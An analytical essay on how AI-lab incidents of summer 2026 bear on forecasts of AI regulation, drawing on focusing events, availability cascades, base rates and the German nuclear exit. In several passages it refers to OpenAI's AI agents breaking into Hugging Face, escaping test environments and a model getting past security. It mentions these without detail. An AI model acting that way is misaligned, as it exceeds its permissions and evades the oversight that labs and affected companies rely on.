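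Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence than either pause, because OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell, and did so because of an internal concern. But the decision came within days of the September pause, and the two probably shared some causes, so they shouldn't count as fully separate evidence. A combined ratio of 2 raises the probability to 75%. It would be lower if it turned out that the researchers had threatened to go public, or that the model wasn't ready for other reasons.

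The same events are also evidence against OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI had spent August strengthening them, and within weeks another model got past its security. A forecaster who becomes more confident that OpenAI is willing to pause should also raise the probability that it will need to pause again.

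## When an event changes AI governance whatever it proves

A dramatic event at an AI lab can be evidence that governance will change without causing the change, or it can cause a change without revealing much about the conditions that preceded it. The likelihood ratio measures only what the event indicates, so a forecaster predicting what governments will do next also has to estimate what the event will cause.

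### Why people act on what they already knew

Alexander thinks dramatic events matter much more for coordination than for belief. His main example is #MeToo, the campaign against sexual abuse that spread in October 2017 after journalists published allegations against the film producer Harvey Weinstein. He argues that Hollywood insiders already knew abuse was widespread, and many knew about Weinstein in particular, but they lacked common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Before the allegations, people who wanted to speak out couldn't tell whether anyone would join them, and they risked retaliation if nobody did. The news coverage gave them a rallying point, because each could assume that the others had seen it and were also deciding whether to speak out.

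The calculation itself is simple. Suppose a lawmaker gains *b* from backing an AI bill that attracts enough support and loses *c* from backing one that doesn't. If *p* is the chance that enough colleagues will join, backing the bill is worthwhile when

*p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*)

If a failed attempt would do three times as much harm as a successful one would do good, backing a bill makes sense only when *p*, the chance of success, is above 75%. A lawmaker might be 85% sure that labs need stricter rules but see only a 50% chance that enough colleagues will join, and so do nothing. If a break-in then raises the 85% to 86% and the 50% to 80%, the lawmaker will back the bill despite having learned almost nothing about labs.

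Alexander's distinction is less clear in practice, because an event that provides little evidence by itself can lead people to produce better evidence. Many people outside Hollywood learned a great deal from #MeToo, partly because the first allegations encouraged other people to make their own. Similarly, OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face in July 2026 prompted Anthropic to search its records, where it found three more break-ins.

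### Focusing events, policy windows and cascades

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a public problem. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Thomas Birkland examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most of them change which issues dominate debate in their field. They can also mobilise interest groups, which often try to widen or contain the issue.

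The Hugging Face break-in had this effect within days. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called one of the behaviours that reporters uncovered afterwards a "red-alert moment for AI regulation". Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open AI tools for security, arguing that Hugging Face had needed open models to respond to the attack. Platformer saw the alliance mostly as a lobbying effort against limits on open models. Supporters and opponents of tighter rules both used the break-in to argue for positions they already held.

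John Kingdon's work on how governments choose which problems to address, first published in 1984, explains why timing matters. He described three largely independent streams: problems people want solved, proposals specialists have worked out, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. A policy window opens when the streams meet, and it can close quickly. A disaster supplies a problem, but a law also needs a workable proposal and politicians willing to pass it. Kingdon found that crises influence transport policy more than health policy, partly because a crash is a public event while illness is scattered and private. He also thought crises and powerful symbols mostly reinforce concerns people already have. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia entry, likewise cautions that the effects of focusing events vary by time and field.

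Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe how alarm can then feed on itself. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. When people talk about a danger, it becomes easier to think of, and so seems more plausible, which leads more people to talk about it. The process combines two others:

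- In an informational cascade, people who know little about a danger adopt the apparent beliefs of others. This can be perfectly rational for each of them, but everyone may end up relying on the same thin evidence.
- In a reputational cascade, people say what they think others want to hear, whatever they privately believe.

Reputational pressure can also keep people quiet about a concern until an event prompts them to speak. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly about the dangers of AI, and people who had kept similar fears private began to voice them. An observer who saw only the public statements would think many people had just changed their minds.

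A model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, whose work Kuran and Sunstein build on, shows how misleading the size of a reaction can be. Suppose 100 lawmakers differ in how many colleagues must back an AI bill before they will. The first needs none, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to 99. The first lawmaker's support brings in the second, the two of them bring in the third, and eventually all 100 back the bill. If the second lawmaker had needed two colleagues instead of one, the bill would have had only one supporter. The lawmakers are almost equally worried about AI in both cases, so the number who back the bill is not good evidence of how worried they are.

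Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who deliberately try to start such cascades. These people may work for companies, campaign groups or the government, and their motives may be selfish or generous. Their campaigns often do good by forcing debate about a neglected problem, but sometimes do great harm by spreading false beliefs.

### How often a focusing event leads to a law

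Nobody has a reliable general estimate of how often dramatic events change policy. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that they lead to different kinds of politics. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, the visible damage broke a deadlock that had held up oil-spill legislation in Congress for fourteen years. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had less concrete results, which Birkland thinks was because its effects were intangible and people were already divided over nuclear power.

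That can be true even if Slovic is right that Three Mile Island led to stricter regulation, because the US nuclear regulator could tighten its rules without waiting for Congress. AI policy could change in the same way. According to Platformer, the Trump administration had made companies limit their models' hacking abilities as a condition of release before anyone knew about the break-in.

The best numbers come from gun policy. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin found in *The impact of mass shootings on gun policy* (2020) that a mass shooting in an American state led to about 15% more gun bills there over the following year. But Democratic-controlled legislatures didn't pass significantly more gun laws, and Republican-controlled ones passed more laws that loosened restrictions. So an event can reliably lead to more bills without leading to the laws most commentators expect.

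Any list of famous disasters will exaggerate how often disasters lead to laws, because people remember some of them for the laws that followed. A fair base rate must also count serious accidents that legislators discussed briefly and then forgot.

### What followed the summer of 2026

Several political changes came soon after the AI incidents of that summer, but all of them had earlier roots.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What came before |
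|---|---|---|
| 21 September | The governor of Texas halts permits for data centres | His opponent had been calling for a moratorium |
| 29 September | Six companies and the White House announce a voluntary safety accord | Companies made similar promises to the White House in 2023 |
| 3 November | Voters side against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures | Opposition had grown for about a year |
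| 3 November | Democrats win control of Congress | The president's party lost House seats in 18 of the 20 midterms from 1946 to 2022 |
| 6–16 November | Democrats describe their plans for AI bills | Some of the same lawmakers had introduced AI bills by 2023 |

Of these, the accord is the most likely to have been influenced by the break-ins. President Trump had rolled back his predecessor's AI policies and repeatedly warned that regulation could slow the United States in its race with China, so a safety agreement from him was more surprising than the one in 2023. The accord's terms, on monitoring models and letting outsiders assess the results, also address what went wrong at OpenAI. But the heads of AI companies had been issuing stark warnings about the technology in general that month, and those might have been enough to produce the accord. Drafts from before July, or accounts from its negotiators,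 would help establish whether the break-ins played a part.

California and New York both enacted important safety laws for developers of the most advanced models in 2025, too early for the incidents to have caused them. If other states copy those laws in 2027, the summer's events may have affected how quickly they acted, but wouldn't be the source of the idea.

The data-centre votes are the easiest to misread, because they were mostly disputes about electricity bills, water, pollution and who decides what a town builds. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the only exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. In Piqua, Ohio, voters recalled the mayor and two commissioners for backing a Meta data centre. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces the movement largely to Memphis,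 where Black-led groups had challenged the pollution from Elon Musk's xAI facility. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes opposition spreading over the past year. For the Texas candidate Gina Hinojosa's call for a moratorium, it links to an article dated 22 July. OpenAI had admitted only the day before that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so her call is unlikely to have been a response to the admission.

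The score of 40 out of 41 also exaggerates how united the country is. Mother Jones reports that citizens' initiatives produced more than half of the measures, and people start such campaigns where they are already angry. Still, opposition does seem broad. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) cites an August survey in which 75% of the public opposed data centres in their own communities, and 76% of voters said the same in NBC's November exit poll. The two polls covered different groups, but they give no sign that the revelations of September and October changed many minds about data centres.

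Politicians and journalists quickly connected the midterm results with AI. Hinojosa unseated the governor of Texas, and Sherrod Brown beat an Ohio senator whom his advertisements called "the face of data centers". In the same exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined two issues, so the answers can't separate fear of AI agents from annoyance about electricity bills. Keith Durkin, who directs a public policy institute at Ohio Northern University, warned in Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) that "it is difficult to draw a direct causal line to candidate losses". His institute's polling linked worries about data centres to the general cost of living. The president's party usually loses ground in midterms, so the change of control in Congress is weak evidence that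 AI decided the elections.

Democrats plan a mixture of AI bills for 2027. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders will introduce several, and that he listed jobs, privacy, children's mental health and democracy as the public's worries. Representative Yvette Clarke wants rules on how AI companies use people's data. These topics didn't need a break-in to become political. By 2023, Clarke had already proposed making campaigns disclose AI-generated material in political advertisements, and Senator Ed Markey was backing a bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons on its own (Axios, *AI bill roundup*, 2023). In September, Sanders also introduced a bill with Representative Greg Casar to ban the development of superintelligence. The summer's incidents could well have influenced that bill, or at least how many people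 are willing to take it seriously.

### Evidence that would separate cause from coincidence

Showing that a law followed an event doesn't show that the event caused it. Some comparisons would help:

- **Early and late votes.** Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, cites a count of 47 data-centre measures that voters had decided by 4 November, apparently including some from earlier in the year. All but one favoured tighter limits. If several of those votes came before July, voters didn't need the break-in to turn against data centres.
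- **Places with different grievances.** If electricity prices drove the votes, support for restrictions should be highest where bills rose most. If fear of AI drove them, support should have risen after July even in places with cheap power and no planned data centre.
- **The text of the bills.** A requirement to report escaped agents within days probably owes something to the summer. A rule about data privacy probably doesn't, especially if the sponsor had proposed it before.
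- **The people who changed their minds.** Lawmakers who opposed AI regulation in June and supported it in October are better evidence of an effect than lawmakers who had supported it since 2023.

Even with good evidence, the answer will be a probability. Let *p*₁ be the chance of a law given the event, and *p*₀ the chance if the event had never happened and everything else had been the same. If the law passes, the chance that it wouldn't have passed without the event is

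(*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁

This assumes that the event never blocks a law that would otherwise have passed, which isn't always true. If a law had a 20% chance of passing with the event and a 10% chance without it, and it passed, there is only a 50% chance that it passed because of the event, even though the event doubled its chances.

### One forecast for the lab and another for the law

A forecaster needs separate probabilities for what a lab is like and what governments will do, each with its own base rate. For example, the probability that OpenAI voluntarily discloses serious failures should depend on its past disclosures and those of similar companies. On the rough figures given earlier, that probability was 40% before the break-in and 40% again by mid-September.

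The probability of an AI law depends on how often Congress passes one. In 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer promised action on AI in "the general category of months", according to Fox News' *The rise of AI*. When ABC News published *The outlook is uncertain for AI regulations* in November 2024, Congress had produced proposals and reports but no AI law. In 2025 it outlawed publishing sexual deepfakes without consent, but by the 2026 midterms it had still imposed no general safety duties on labs.

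A forecaster might want to estimate the chance that a federal law requiring leading labs to report serious incidents will pass by the end of 2028. Two Congresses in a row have passed nothing like it. If the forecaster would have put the chance at 10% for any one Congress before seeing that record, and gave that estimate the weight of two observations, Lévêque's formula for repeated occasions gives (0 + 2 × 0.1)/(2 + 2), or 5%, for the next Congress.

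That is only a starting point, because the next Congress will be unusual. Trump can veto any bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses. Sanders thinks the president may be persuadable, and told NPR that Trump "changes his mind every day". With these invented figures, the forecaster can compare the actual world with one where Democrats still won Congress but the break-in never happened:

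| | Congress passes the law | Trump signs it, or Congress overrides him | Law takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the break-in | 40% | 30% | 12% |
| Without it | 30% | 25% | 7.5% |

The break-in raises the chance that the law passes from 7.5% to 12%. That 4.5-point increase is larger than the 2.5 points that the change of Congress adds to the base rate. If the law passes, there is a 37.5% chance that the break-in made the difference. The 12% is enough for a forecast, but people also need the 7.5% to estimate how much another break-in might add or to decide how much credit the first one deserves.

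The two forecasts can affect each other, but Congress passing the law would be almost no evidence that OpenAI hides its failures, because lawmakers will mostly have read the same news as everyone else. Pandey reports that Democrats plan to bring AI executives to Washington to testify. Those hearings may be more informative, because sworn answers can be checked against documents. Once a law required reporting, OpenAI's disclosures would also be weaker evidence of its candour.

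### Using the moment, and writing laws for the last crisis

The argument for using a dramatic event is that problems can otherwise wait years for attention. Specialists already knew that tankers leak, but the Exxon Valdez spill ended fourteen years of delay. If campaigners refuse on principle to exploit such events, only less scrupulous people will exploit them. Alexander calls campaigns that exploit these events a necessary evil.

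The argument against legislating soon after an event is that hurried laws tend to address whatever just happened. Thomas A. Birkland found that after September 2001 the United States government concentrated on terrorism and paid less attention to natural disasters (Scholars Strategy Network, *Thomas A. Birkland*). The consequences became clear when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. Kuran and Sunstein propose protecting civil servants from sudden public demands, requiring independent review of the science, and publishing reliable information about risks so that people depend less on rumour.

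Hasty reactions can be hard to judge even years later. A 1999 article by Kuran and Sunstein lists the response to TWA Flight 800, an airliner that exploded off New York in 1996, as an example of a costly error. Many people suspected a bomb and the government tightened airport security, but investigators traced the explosion to a fuel tank. Two years after the article appeared, the September 11 hijackings showed that airport security had still been too weak.

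Germany's exit from nuclear power is the most disputed example. In 2002 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law under which the last reactors would have closed in about 2022. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years in late 2010. Within days of the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, she suspended the extension and took the oldest reactors offline, and that summer parliament voted to close the rest by the end of 2022. The last three shut in April 2023. IPS Journal says that public opposition after Fukushima led the government to shut down all of the country's reactors, but this account leaves out the 2002 law.

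Fukushima brought the end of German nuclear power forward by more than a decade compared with the 2010 plan, but hardly changed the date compared with the 2002 law. The disaster's effect therefore depends on whether the 2010 extension would otherwise have survived the next change of government, which nobody can know.

Critics say the disaster revealed little about German reactors, which face no comparable tsunamis, and that the closures did harm. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2022 that replacing the lost nuclear power, mainly with coal and imports, cost society between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly through deaths from air pollution. Some of this cost would have occurred without Fukushima, because the 2002 law would have closed some of the same reactors in the same years.

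Merkel defended the nuclear exit by saying that the disaster had changed her view of the risk, because it happened in a country as technically advanced as Japan. That is a reasonable update about regulators in rich countries, but by itself it supports inspecting German plants and their regulator more than closing the plants before the coal stations. Supporters of the exit argue more convincingly that many Germans had opposed nuclear power for decades, partly because of its waste, and that the disaster let them restore a policy their parliament had already chosen in calmer times.

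Lawmakers can apply a similar test to the AI bills of 2027 by asking whether they would still want each provision if OpenAI had caught its agents within an hour. A duty to report serious incidents passes easily, since near misses are worth knowing about too. Detailed rules on how contractors must disconnect test machines from the internet might fail, because they wouldn't address harm caused by an agent doing ordinary work for a customer.
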